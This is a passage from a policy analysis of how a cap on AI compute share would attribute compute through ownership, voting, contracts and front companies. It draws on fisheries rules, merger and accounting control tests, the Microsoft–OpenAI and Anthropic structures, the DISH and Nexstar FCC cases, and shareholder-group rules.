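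Counting only majorities leaves out an actor with 45% of each of ten companies. A cap can deal with this by counting controlled companies in full and a fraction of the others:

total = own compute + all compute of controlled companies + owned fraction of other companies' compute

The fraction in the last term should include the full stakes held by controlled companies. If P owned 25% of a further company, X's total would include 25% of that company's compute rather than 15%, because X decides how P votes the whole stake. The last term will often overstate what a passive investor can direct, but it is still a useful backstop because it reduces the benefit of staying just below a majority.

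### How fisheries count

American fisheries have enforced share caps for decades, and their rules differ on how to count ownership through chains of companies. The American Fisheries Act of 1998 bars any one entity from harvesting more than 17.5% of the pollock in the main Bering Sea fishery. If one company owns or controls 10% or more of another, they count as one entity. Regulators multiply the stakes along a chain to see whether an indirect holding reaches 10%. If it does, the held company's whole catch counts toward the cap.

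The Pacific coast trawl programme caps the fishing quota each person can hold, at 2.7% for the main group of species other than whiting. If a person owns part of a company, only the matching fraction of the company's quota counts toward this cap. A separate limit covers quota the person controls, by whatever means, so a majority owner can't avoid the limits by counting only a fraction of the company's quota. Together, these rules are close to the combined formula above.

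Suppose a company catches 6% of the fish itself and owns 10% of another company that catches 12%. Under the pollock rule its total is 18%, which breaks the 17.5% limit. Under the Pacific fraction its total is 7.2%. If it cuts its stake from 10% to 9%, its pollock total falls to 6%, while its Pacific total falls only to about 7.1%. The pollock rule is easy to check, but it is hard on investors whose stakes are large enough to count and too small to give them control. In 2006 Congress made an exception for the groups that represent villages in western Alaska, so these groups' holdings now count only in proportion to their ownership.

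The same choice would matter for AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 11% of the world's running chips two months later. The pollock rule would add all 11% to Microsoft's total, except the chips already counted there because Microsoft owns them. Proportional attribution would add at most about 3%, and a majority test would add nothing. A 10% stake seems too small to justify full attribution under a cap on power without other evidence of control.

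### Affiliate clauses in AI law

Some AI laws already count related companies together, but they do so to decide who must follow a rule, not to limit anyone's share of power. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A large technology company therefore can't avoid these duties by placing its AI lab in a subsidiary with no revenue.

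SB 53 counts all the revenue of a lab's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies toward the lab, and it has no percentage test for control. A power cap should count the lab's chips toward the parent's total but not the parent's chips toward the lab's, since a subsidiary can't give orders to its owner.

The newest American chip rule is based on both ownership and the amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement, in force since 19 November 2026, for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. It applies when a data centre provides these customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that are networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading the machines across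 several buildings.

Like the earlier chip rules, this rule sorts customers by where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered, but some companies have no clear parent. If a Chinese, a Japanese and an Emirati investor each own a third of a company, the control algorithm finds no parent, even if one of the three makes every important decision.

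## Test for control without a majority stake

Merger authorities and accountants often have to work out who runs a company that has no majority owner. They look at who can set the budget, choose the managers or block the others' plans. Their tests differ in how much influence they require and in whether that influence must come from legal rights.

### Decisive influence and material influence

Under the European Union's merger regulation, control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company, whether through shares, contracts or other means. A minority stake can be enough if the other shareholders rarely vote. Suppose an investor holds 40% of the votes, and shareholders with 70% of the votes, including that investor, usually attend meetings. The investor casts 40/70, or about 57%, of the votes at those meetings. At that level of attendance, any stake above 35% gives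 a majority.

EU law also recognises *joint control*, in which two or more parents can each block the decisions that set a company's strategy. The European Commission's guidance counts vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior managers. It doesn't count vetoes over changes to the company's statutes or over its liquidation, because these only protect an investor's money. A strict-majority test assigns an equal joint venture to nobody, but under EU law it usually has two controllers. Three investors with a third each normally have no control if any two can outvote the other and their alliances shift. But if a contract lets one of them appoint the chief executive and set the budget, that investor controls the company alone.

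The UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control. The highest is outright voting control. Below it is "de facto control", the ability to determine a company's policy in practice, and below that is "material influence", the ability to affect the policy significantly, for example by vetoing proposals. Policy means the company's strategic direction and commercial aims. The authority sees no "bright line" between the two lower levels and judges each relationship as a whole.

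Merger authorities can use a low threshold because a finding of influence only allows them to review a deal. Under a power cap, the same finding could add a whole company's compute to someone's total. Full attribution is therefore appropriate when an actor can determine the company's policy, while disclosure and monitoring are better suited to cases of material influence.

Joint control needs separate treatment, because counting all of a venture's compute toward each parent would credit both with compute that neither can direct alone. If a contract reserves half the chips for each parent, it is more accurate to count half toward each.

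### Power, returns and Chinese contract structures

The accounting standard IFRS 10, which applies in most countries outside the United States, determines when a company must include another in its accounts. An investor controls a company if it meets three conditions:

- It has *power*, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the company's returns.
- It is exposed to those returns, so that it gains or loses with the company's performance.
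- It can use its power to affect the returns it receives.

For an AI developer, these activities would include choosing which models to train and dividing compute between research and customers. In the standard's examples, whether an investor without a majority has power depends on how the other votes are held. An investor with 48% of the votes has power if thousands of others hold 1% or less each and have no agreement to act together, but an investor with 45% does not if two others hold 26% each, because those two can outvote it.

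A power cap should drop the conditions about returns. They make sense in financial accounts, because readers want to know who stands to gain or lose money, but someone who directs a company's computers without taking any profit still has the power that a cap is meant to limit.

IFRS 10 and its American counterpart matter particularly for Chinese internet companies. China restricts foreign ownership in the sector, so companies such as Alibaba raised money abroad through a *variable interest entity*, or VIE. Foreigners buy shares in a holding company, often registered in the Cayman Islands. The holding company's Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with a separate firm that holds the licences and belongs to Chinese citizens, often the founders. The owners pledge their shares to the subsidiary, sign over their votes and grant it an option to buy the firm. The firm pays most of its profit to the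 subsidiary as fees. The holding company can then include the firm in its accounts without owning any of it.

A count based on the register would add the licensed firm's chips to the totals of its Chinese owners. A count based on the contracts would add them to the holding company's total, and the authority would then have to find out who controls that company. It may be the same founder. Richard Liu, for example, has held most of the votes in the online retailer JD.com with less than a fifth of its shares. Foreign shareholders in such a company have a claim on profits but little power.

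The contracts can also fail. In 2011 Yahoo, then a major shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, had passed to a Chinese company mostly owned by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba stopped including Alipay in its accounts. An authority should therefore count control by contract only while the contract works in practice, and check who gives the licensed firm its orders.

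### Microsoft and OpenAI

In March 2025, the CMA applied the British levels of control to OpenAI, a leading AI developer. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, more than any other investor, but it had no right to appoint a director and its vetoes were mostly protective. It did have an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and it had been the company's only supplier of compute for several years.

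The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. During those four days, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without this support, but concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events, not driven them. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition in which most employees threatened to resign.

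Microsoft had a stronger hold through its supply of compute, which the CMA found it could use to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Its commercial rights may also have given it influence. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also raised money from new investors and pursued deals with third parties against Microsoft's interests. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, which allowed OpenAI to pursue the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's policy.

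The CMA could act only on a recent rise in the level of control, so its decision was not a finding that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was harmless. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that change had passed. A power cap would have to apply to the current level of control, no matter when the actor gained it.

The CMA gave particular weight to the January 2025 changes, which came 13 months into its investigation. Companies under a power cap could likewise loosen a contract before the count and tighten it afterwards, so the authority enforcing the cap should examine their conduct over several years and read internal documents. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The published decision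 withholds much of this evidence as confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close Microsoft came to control.

### What cloud partners receive besides shares

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, suggests that such levers are common. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using company documents up to September 2024. All three partnerships gave the cloud company a large financial interest in the developer and required the developer to spend much of the investment on that company's cloud services. Some also gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, a right to consult with the developer's leaders or advance notice of important decisions. Contracts and technical barriers could make it costly for a developer to switch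 cloud providers.

An attribution rule that looked only at shares and votes would miss all of this. But the FTC staff combined or anonymised much of the information, so it is often unclear which company held which right. They also noted that the companies had used their rights to varying degrees, and made no finding on whether any partner controlled another. An authority could use the report as a list of contract terms to ask for, but not as evidence that a developer's compute should be attributed to a particular cloud company.

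### Anthropic's shares, votes and board seats

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that separates profits, votes and board seats. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Yes | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
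| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers matters put to shareholders as a whole. Shareholders use it to elect three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors, so the chain of control above the trust ends with them rather than with an owner.

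EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took its figures from the preliminary filing, which assumed a price of $74 a share. Anthropic then sold more shares, at $83 each, so Google's $10 billion investment bought fewer shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the figures from the final prospectus, 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Those figures exclude the 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had bought all 147 million, which lowers both stakes by roughly 0.15 percentage points.

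The tests point to different actors:

| Test | Actor with control or influence |
|---|---|
| At least 25% of the stock | Neither Amazon nor Google |
| Majority of the general vote | The founders' company |
| Right to choose most directors | The trust |
| EU decisive influence | Probably the trust, and possibly the founders too |
| UK material influence | The trust and the founders, and probably Amazon and Google |
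| IFRS 10 | Possibly nobody |

IFRS 10 gives the oddest result. Amazon and Google share in Anthropic's profits but have no votes to direct it. The trust can choose most of the board but has no claim on profits. The founders' company also has no claim on profits, although its members may own ordinary stock themselves, and its votes elect only a minority of directors. Under a power cap that copied the accounting test, Anthropic might therefore count as having no controller, even though two small groups plainly govern it.

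Choosing between those two groups is harder. In an ordinary dispute over the budget or the chief executive, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them leave. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the founders' control ends when fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

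An actor may also have the right to elect most of a board without currently having a majority on it. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted in October that one of the four board seats the trust elects was vacant. This left three trust-elected directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's right to elect directors still mattered because it could restore its majority by filling the seat, but that right would not have decided a vote held that week.

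Even a full board may find its legal power hard to use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that pressure from employees and investors quickly reversed Altman's dismissal at OpenAI. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

For now, an authority could add Anthropic's compute to the totals of both the founders' company and the trust. This would probably put neither near a 25% cap, because Anthropic used about 7% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. The choice between them would matter if the founders or the trustees also controlled another large AI company.

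### Unconverted notes and other people's votes

Amazon's 14.6% leaves out some of its convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. According to Lichtenberg, converting them all would raise Amazon's holding from about 1.94 billion shares to 3.48 billion, or 23.6% of the company. The new shares would dilute Google's stake to about 12%. Amazon would then be just below a 25% ownership threshold and far above the 10% at which the American pollock rule counts a whole company.

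The notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the public offering. Its stake is already higher, so the remaining notes currently appear unable to convert. But a limit that an investor can waive for itself is a weak reason to ignore the shares it blocks. IFRS 10 counts potential votes if the holder has a practical ability to obtain them. A power cap could apply the same principle to ownership by counting any shares that an actor can acquire by its own decision and excluding those that need someone else's consent.

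Notes need attention because an actor approaching a cap on shares could use them to keep its financial interest while reporting a smaller stake. EconoTimes reported that if Google's $10 billion purchase had taken it over an ownership threshold in its agreement, Google would have bought fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note.

Conversion would not give Amazon control if the new shares were also Class N, because 23.6% of the stock would still carry no ordinary votes. A sale could have more effect. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Suppose Amazon and Google held all the Class N stock and Amazon sold its entire 14.6% to one buyer. Class A would then make up 86.6% of the stock and share 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have

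(14.6 / 86.6) × 49.9% ≈ 8.4%

of that vote. Amazon can't cast these votes itself, but it can choose who receives them.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote two charities' shares in the company. An ownership test would count these shares toward the charities, but a control test should count their votes toward Amodei, since the charities can't take them back. If a proxy were revocable and required Amodei to follow a charity's instructions, the votes should count toward the charity.

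The proxies don't change who wins the general vote, because the founders' company already has 50.1% of it. If the charities held 3% of the Class A shares, for example, the proxies would give Amodei about 1.5% of the general vote. That would rise to 3% if the founders' special share lost its votes, so the proxies could matter more once the founders' formal control ended.

### Suppliers with no votes

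Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's compute, renting 6 percentage points from one supplier and 4 from others. The supplier has no shares or votes in the developer, but the developer would collapse if the supplier withdrew. Under a rule that counts compute toward both its owner and its user, the supplier's total of 22% already includes the 6 points. If the supplier's power over the developer counts as control, the other 4 points are added too, which brings the total to 26%, above a 25% cap.

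The argument for counting a dependent developer toward its supplier's share is that a credible threat to withdraw can work as well as a vote. If the developer can't survive without the supplier, the supplier may be able to choose which models the developer trains and which customers it refuses, even when the developer uses machines rented from others. The supplier may never have to carry out the threat. If dependence never counted, an actor near the cap could give up its votes in a developer but keep directing it through the supply contract.

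Existing law is divided on this argument. The CMA accepts that a supplier of money or compute can gain influence or even control over a developer without formal governance rights, if the developer depends on it enough. The European Commission's guidance also allows for control through economic dependence, but its example combines very important long-term supply contracts or loans with structural links such as a shareholding. Under IFRS 10, the strictest of the three, economic dependence alone doesn't give an investor power over a company.

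The main objection is that nearly every essential supplier would qualify as a controller, much as counting the power to cut off chips would give Nvidia a huge total. Even the developer's local electricity utility would appear to be a major AI power, although it can't tell the developer what to train.

Dependence also often runs both ways. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Amazon cut off Anthropic to punish it, Amazon would risk that contract and damage a company in which it held shares worth about $161 billion at the offer price.

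Under a workable test, the authority would first establish whether the supplier could stop the developer's business by cutting off supply. It could if replacing the supplier would take longer than the notice period plus the time the developer can keep going without it. If a replacement takes 18 months, the notice period is 3 months and the developer can last another 4, the threat to cut off supply is serious. With two years' notice, it is much weaker. The authority would then need evidence that the supplier could use the threat to determine the developer's policy, such as instructions the developer followed against its own interests. If the supplier could only halt the work, its power would belong under the separate limit on leverage.

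Broadcom, a chip company, comes close to the hard case. It leases computing equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", as Rijo explains. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares in November. But Anthropic doesn't seem to need Broadcom's credit, because by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing it had about $131 billion on hand before the public offering. The equipment may be harder to replace than the loans. Zinner points out that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. On this evidence, Broadcom has leverage over Anthropic but doesn't control it.

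Amazon and Google have more ways to influence Anthropic. They supply compute, own large stakes and sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own need for compute first. Amazon and Google therefore both seem likely to have material influence. But they compete with each other, so Anthropic can use one as leverage against the other in negotiations, which OpenAI could not do when Microsoft was its only supplier.

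If an authority treated Google as Anthropic's controller, the chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon and others would count toward Google's total. Google's share of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would rise from about 25% to as much as 31%. Before making a change of that size, the authority should have evidence that Google directs the work Anthropic does on machines owned by Google's competitors.

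## Look behind nominees and front companies

Unlike an ordinary subsidiary, whose papers name its parent, a *front company* has an independent owner on paper but is run by someone else. Suppose a developer near a power cap lends a former employee the money to set up a data-centre company, keeps an option to buy that company cheaply, and sends its own engineers to run the machines. The developer holds no shares or votes, so an algorithm that follows votes doesn't detect the tie. The evidence is in the loan, the option, the staffing and the records of who makes the decisions.

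A front doesn't have to be secret. In the leading American case, two small companies told the regulator about their ties to a large investor, and the dispute was over whether those ties amounted to control.

### DISH Network and the two small bidders

Between November 2014 and January 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, auctioned radio spectrum licences. It offered a 25% discount to businesses with average annual revenue of $15 million or less. Two of the biggest winners, SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless, were 14 and 8 days old at the application deadline and had no officers, directors or revenue. Together they won 702 of the 1,614 licences with bids of $13.3 billion, and claimed about $3.3 billion in discounts.

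DISH Network, a satellite television company, indirectly owned 85% of each of two bidders in an FCC auction and financed about 98% of their bids. Both bidders described its stake as non-controlling. The auction offered discounts to bidders with low revenue, but a bidder's revenue included that of anyone who controlled it in fact, and DISH took in about $13 billion a year. In August 2015 the FCC found that DISH controlled both companies and refused them the discounts.

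The FCC asked six questions: who runs the company's daily operations, who hires and fires its staff, whether it has free use of its own equipment, who pays its costs, who receives its profits, and who sets its policy. Judge Pillard (2017), in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, went through the contract terms behind the answers:

- DISH managed almost every part of both businesses. To end this arrangement without cause, a company had to give 12 months' notice and repay billions of dollars at a higher interest rate.
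- Neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission.
- Neither could borrow more than $25 million from anyone else, a trivial sum beside the cost of a national network.
- Both had to use technology compatible with DISH's, although DISH had not yet chosen any.
- DISH could block a sale of either company for ten years.
- After five years, each company had a single 30-day window in which it could make DISH buy it at a guaranteed profit.

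The other terms made it almost impossible for the small companies not to use the last one, even though it looks like a right. A company that did not use it in time would owe billions of dollars within two years, with no network to earn the money and no other way to borrow it. The date also suited DISH, because after five years a small business could sell itself to a large one without paying a penalty to the FCC.

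The contracts also stated that each company had "unfettered use" of its equipment and ultimate authority over its staff. The appeals court agreed with the FCC that these phrases mattered little compared with the specific terms. But in 2017 it sent the case back to the agency, because the FCC had not warned the companies that they would get no chance to fix the problem.

The companies and DISH rewrote the contracts in 2018. They ended the management agreements, dropped the pay limit and cut each company's debt to $500 million. The FCC accepted that these changes resolved its concerns about staff and equipment, but it still found that DISH controlled the companies. Judge Millett (2022) explains in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* that DISH could now veto any significant borrowing and refuse to let the companies lease out their licences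 "for any reason or no reason". The companies' own expert had named leasing as a way for them to survive without selling to DISH. The two companies had also agreed to nearly identical terms, although Northstar had originally borrowed almost $2 billion more than SNR.

The court upheld the FCC's decision. By then DISH had bought nearly all of Northstar's common shares, and SNR's owners had used their right to sell, much as the FCC had predicted.

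DISH's chairman, Charlie Ergen, said the companies had dealt with every control issue and that the FCC had declined repeated requests to meet, according to RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*. The advocacy group Public Knowledge saw the bidders as real new competitors. In the Benton Institute's *Public Knowledge Responds to D.C. Circuit SNR Wireless v. FCC Decision* (2017), it called their success the largest single win of FCC licences by minority-owned businesses. Small companies can't build national networks without a rich backer, and Pillard acknowledges a "fine line" between the oversight a backer needs and control.

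FCC precedent lets an investor have a say over new shares, senior pay, very large spending, heavy debt, the sale of major assets and changes in corporate structure. DISH's veto over debt resembled one of these ordinary protections, but it amounted to control because the companies could do almost nothing without borrowing. Similarly, a veto over leasing major assets could give an investor control of a company whose only business is renting out chips, though it would matter little in a software company with a few servers.

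### Television's partner companies

The FCC also enforces a cap that resembles a power cap. No company may own television stations that together reach more than 39% of American households with a television. UHF stations (channel 14 and above) are counted as reaching only half the households in their market, and each market counts only once.

Nexstar, the country's largest owner of stations, was at 39.2% in April 2024, which the rules allow if population growth causes the excess. Its partner, Mission Broadcasting, belonged to two individuals and held 29 stations. The FCC's *Consent to Assign the License of WADL(TV), Mount Clemens, Michigan* (2024) describes the companies' ties. Nexstar helped run every Mission station and guaranteed Mission's bank debt. For its services, it received nearly all the cash left after Mission paid its costs and debts. It could also buy all of Mission's stock for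 five times the stations' annual cash flow, less Mission's debt, or for $100,000 if that was more. For example, if the stations' annual cash flow was $30 million and Mission owed $150 million, the price would be $100,000.

In its accounts, Nexstar treated Mission as a variable interest entity, the same category as the Chinese licence-holding firms that foreign-listed companies control by contract. Nexstar told investors that it had a controlling financial interest in Mission, but Mission's stations did not count toward Nexstar's total under the cap.

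Nexstar owned a station in 25 of Mission's 26 markets. Counting Mission's stations there would have changed Nexstar's national reach very little, because each market counts once. Those stations mainly helped Nexstar avoid a separate limit on how many stations one company may own in a market. The exception was New York, where Nexstar had sold WPIX to comply with the national cap. Mission bought WPIX from that buyer in 2020, and Nexstar then ran the station in exchange for all its revenue.

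In March 2024 the FCC found that Nexstar had apparently taken control of WPIX and broken the cap, and proposed a fine of $1.8 million. Nexstar had hired and disciplined staff, reviewed budgets and negotiated with cable companies, according to The Desk. Nexstar replied that the FCC was trying to overturn its own 2020 approval of the purchase, according to Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024). The objection has some merit, since Mission had disclosed the agreements. But the FCC also based its finding on how the companies had carried out the agreements, as Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture* explains. An authority that approves contracts should therefore reserve the right to review how the parties carry them out.

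Nexstar has since sought a much larger exception. In August 2025 it agreed to buy a rival, Tegna. The combined company would have 265 stations reaching 80% of households, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Approves Nexstar-Tegna Deal Creating Local TV Giant* (2026), or 54.5% if UHF stations are counted at half weight. The FCC waived the cap in March in *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026). Opponents had argued that Nexstar's partner companies already put it in breach of the ownership rules. The FCC called this argument moot and left the WPIX case open.

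Whether the FCC had the power to waive the cap is disputed. Its chairman, Carr (2026), told Congress that the 39% figure is an agency rule, not a limit fixed by statute. In a statement published by the FCC, a dissenter objected that the agency's Media Bureau had no authority to decide such a new question without the full commission. In July a federal appeals court dismissed the challenges to the approval, according to *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026).

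Thirteen states and DirecTV, a pay-TV company that carries local stations' channels, are challenging the merger separately under antitrust law, and a judge in California has blocked it for now with an injunction. In August the judge ruled that Nexstar had violated the injunction through appointments to Tegna's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). Nexstar had put three of its officials on the board without telling the court, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*. An appeals court heard arguments about the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*) and appears not to have ruled by early December. The trial is set for July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

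A company that can persuade the regulator to waive a cap doesn't need a front company, so the power to grant waivers requires as much care as the attribution rule.

### When one president controls everything

British sanctions on Russia cover companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls, and English courts have had to decide how far informal control counts. Under one test, a person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, by whatever means, get it to follow their wishes in most cases or in significant respects. Unlike OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, this test can cover a front company even if the person who really controls it owns no shares.

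In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), a Russian bank owned almost entirely by Russia's central bank sued the businessman Boris Mints and others. The defendants tried to halt the claim by arguing that President Vladimir Putin, who is under sanctions, controlled the bank. The Court of Appeal let the claim continue for other reasons, so its comments on control were not binding. But it said the test for control made no exception for power that comes from political office, and accepted that Putin might control every company in Russia on this reading.

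The British government responded within weeks with guidance saying that a sanctioned official is not presumed to control a company merely because the company is based in the official's country.

*Litasco v Der Mond* (2023) narrowed the idea of control. Litasco, a Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, claimed payment for oil. The buyer argued that Putin or Lukoil's former president controlled Litasco. The judge, Sir David Foxton, ordered payment. He read the control test as covering influence that a person already has over a company's affairs, not influence that the person could gain by choosing to step in.

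*Hellard v Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024) reached a similar result. Trustees handling a Russian banker's bankruptcy asked whether they could deal with creditor banks that a Russian state agency was winding up. The judge found that Putin did not control the banks, and distinguished control someone has now from control they might obtain later.

The narrower reading suits a power cap better. The broad one would count every chip in the country as an authoritarian leader's personal holding, and no sale between local companies could reduce the total. Rivals would also have a motive to allege control, as the defendants did in *Mints* and *Litasco*. An existing option to buy a company differs from a ruler's general ability to seize it, because the option is a specific tie that the parties created.

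However, the narrow reading can miss a company whose managers guess what the president wants and do it unasked, because there may be no instruction to find. An authority could look for decisions that make sense only as obedience, such as turning down a profitable customer whom the government dislikes. If it finds none, it should count the president's ability to step in under the separate limit on leverage.

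### A checklist of evidence

A test that catches nearly every front can still be of little use on its own if it also flags many honest companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one large outside backer, and 50 of them are fronts. Checking whether the backer supplied most of the money might flag 48 of the fronts but also 400 of the 950 honest companies, so only about one flagged company in nine would be a front. Requiring proof that the company obeyed its backer against its own interests might flag 20 fronts and 5 honest companies. Four in five flagged companies would then be fronts, but the test would miss the other 30 fronts. An authority could use the first test to choose whom to investigate and the second to decide whose total to change.

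The ratings below are rough judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Sign of a front | How easily can a front fake independence on this point? | How often do honest firms show the same sign? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is new, with no staff or revenue | Very easily, by buying an old company | Often, especially start-ups |
| One backer supplies nearly all the money | Easily, by borrowing from a bank with the backer's guarantee | Often |
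| The backer guarantees the company's debts | With some difficulty, since the lender will want it in writing | Sometimes |
| The backer runs daily operations or chooses the staff | Fairly easily, by moving people onto the company's payroll | Often, as in hotels and franchises |
| The backer can buy the company cheaply at any time | Fairly easily, if the parties trust an unwritten promise | Sometimes, but rarely at a token price |
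| The backer can veto ordinary borrowing, leasing or hiring | Fairly easily, by moving the veto into a loan contract | Rarely, though vetoes over major deals are common |
| Most of the profit goes to the backer as fees or interest | With some difficulty, since the money leaves a trail | Sometimes |
| The company never competes with its backer or deals with the backer's rivals | With difficulty, because real competition costs the backer money | Sometimes, especially in small markets |
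| The company follows instructions that harm its own interests | With difficulty, if investigators can read messages and question staff | Rarely |

Several common signs of outside control can be strong evidence if they reinforce one another. DISH supplied nearly all the money, could stop the two companies from raising more elsewhere, and offered to buy them out before their debts fell due. Many honest start-ups accept one of these terms, but a founder who hoped to stay independent would have little reason to accept all three.

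## Decide when separate companies count as one group

Two companies can combine their power even if neither owns, runs or finances the other. Suppose one has 15% of the world's compute and another has 14%, and they agree to outbid a smaller rival for every chip it needs. A 25% cap wouldn't stop them if the authority counted them separately. Lawyers say that parties who coordinate under an agreement or understanding are *acting in concert*, and so count as one. Financial regulators have dealt with such coordination for decades.

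### Shareholder groups in the United States

An investor who acquires more than 5% of an American listed company has to disclose the stake publicly. Investors who act as a group in buying, holding or selling the shares count as one person. Three funds with 2% each therefore have to disclose their stakes only if they act together. If a group holds more than 10%, its members also generally have to give the company any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within six months (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026).

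Investors can form a group without a written contract. In *Augenbaum v. Anson*, a shareholder of Genius Brands sued several funds that had joined the same private financing in March 2020 and allegedly sold about $500 million of shares by August. A federal court in New York let the claim continue because a jury could infer an agreement from the funds' behavior. The bank arranging the deal had told the funds about one another's intentions, and the lead investor's lawyers had exchanged comments and drafts with other funds. The investors won an earlier case, *Litzler v. CC Investments* (2006), in which the only evidence of a group was a common contract that one lawyer had negotiated for all of them.

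The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, issued guidance on groups in 2023. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, shareholders count as a group only if the evidence shows at least an informal arrangement, or coordination toward a common purpose. They may discuss a company, meet its managers together and submit a joint non-binding proposal without becoming a group.

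Investors can become a group without agreeing to anything. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rules* describes an investor who tells others that it will soon have to disclose a large stake, intending them to buy shares too. The investor forms a group with anyone who buys as a direct result.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research organization, objects that the guidance is too vague. Its *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) argues that large funds now avoid frank conversations with activist investors, in case a later vote or purchase makes them look like a group. The committee wants the SEC to require documented evidence of a "meeting of the minds". Under a power cap, that standard would reward companies for writing nothing down. But the committee is right that people need to know which conversations won't make them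 a group. AI developers, for example, should not count as a bloc just because they meet to compare safety methods.

### Concert parties in British takeovers

Under the UK's Takeover Code, a buyer whose shares reach 30% of a company's votes must offer to buy out all the other shareholders. The offer must include a cash option at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous 12 months, according to Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Shares held by the buyer's *concert parties* count toward the 30%. These are people who cooperate with the buyer, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to gain control of the company.

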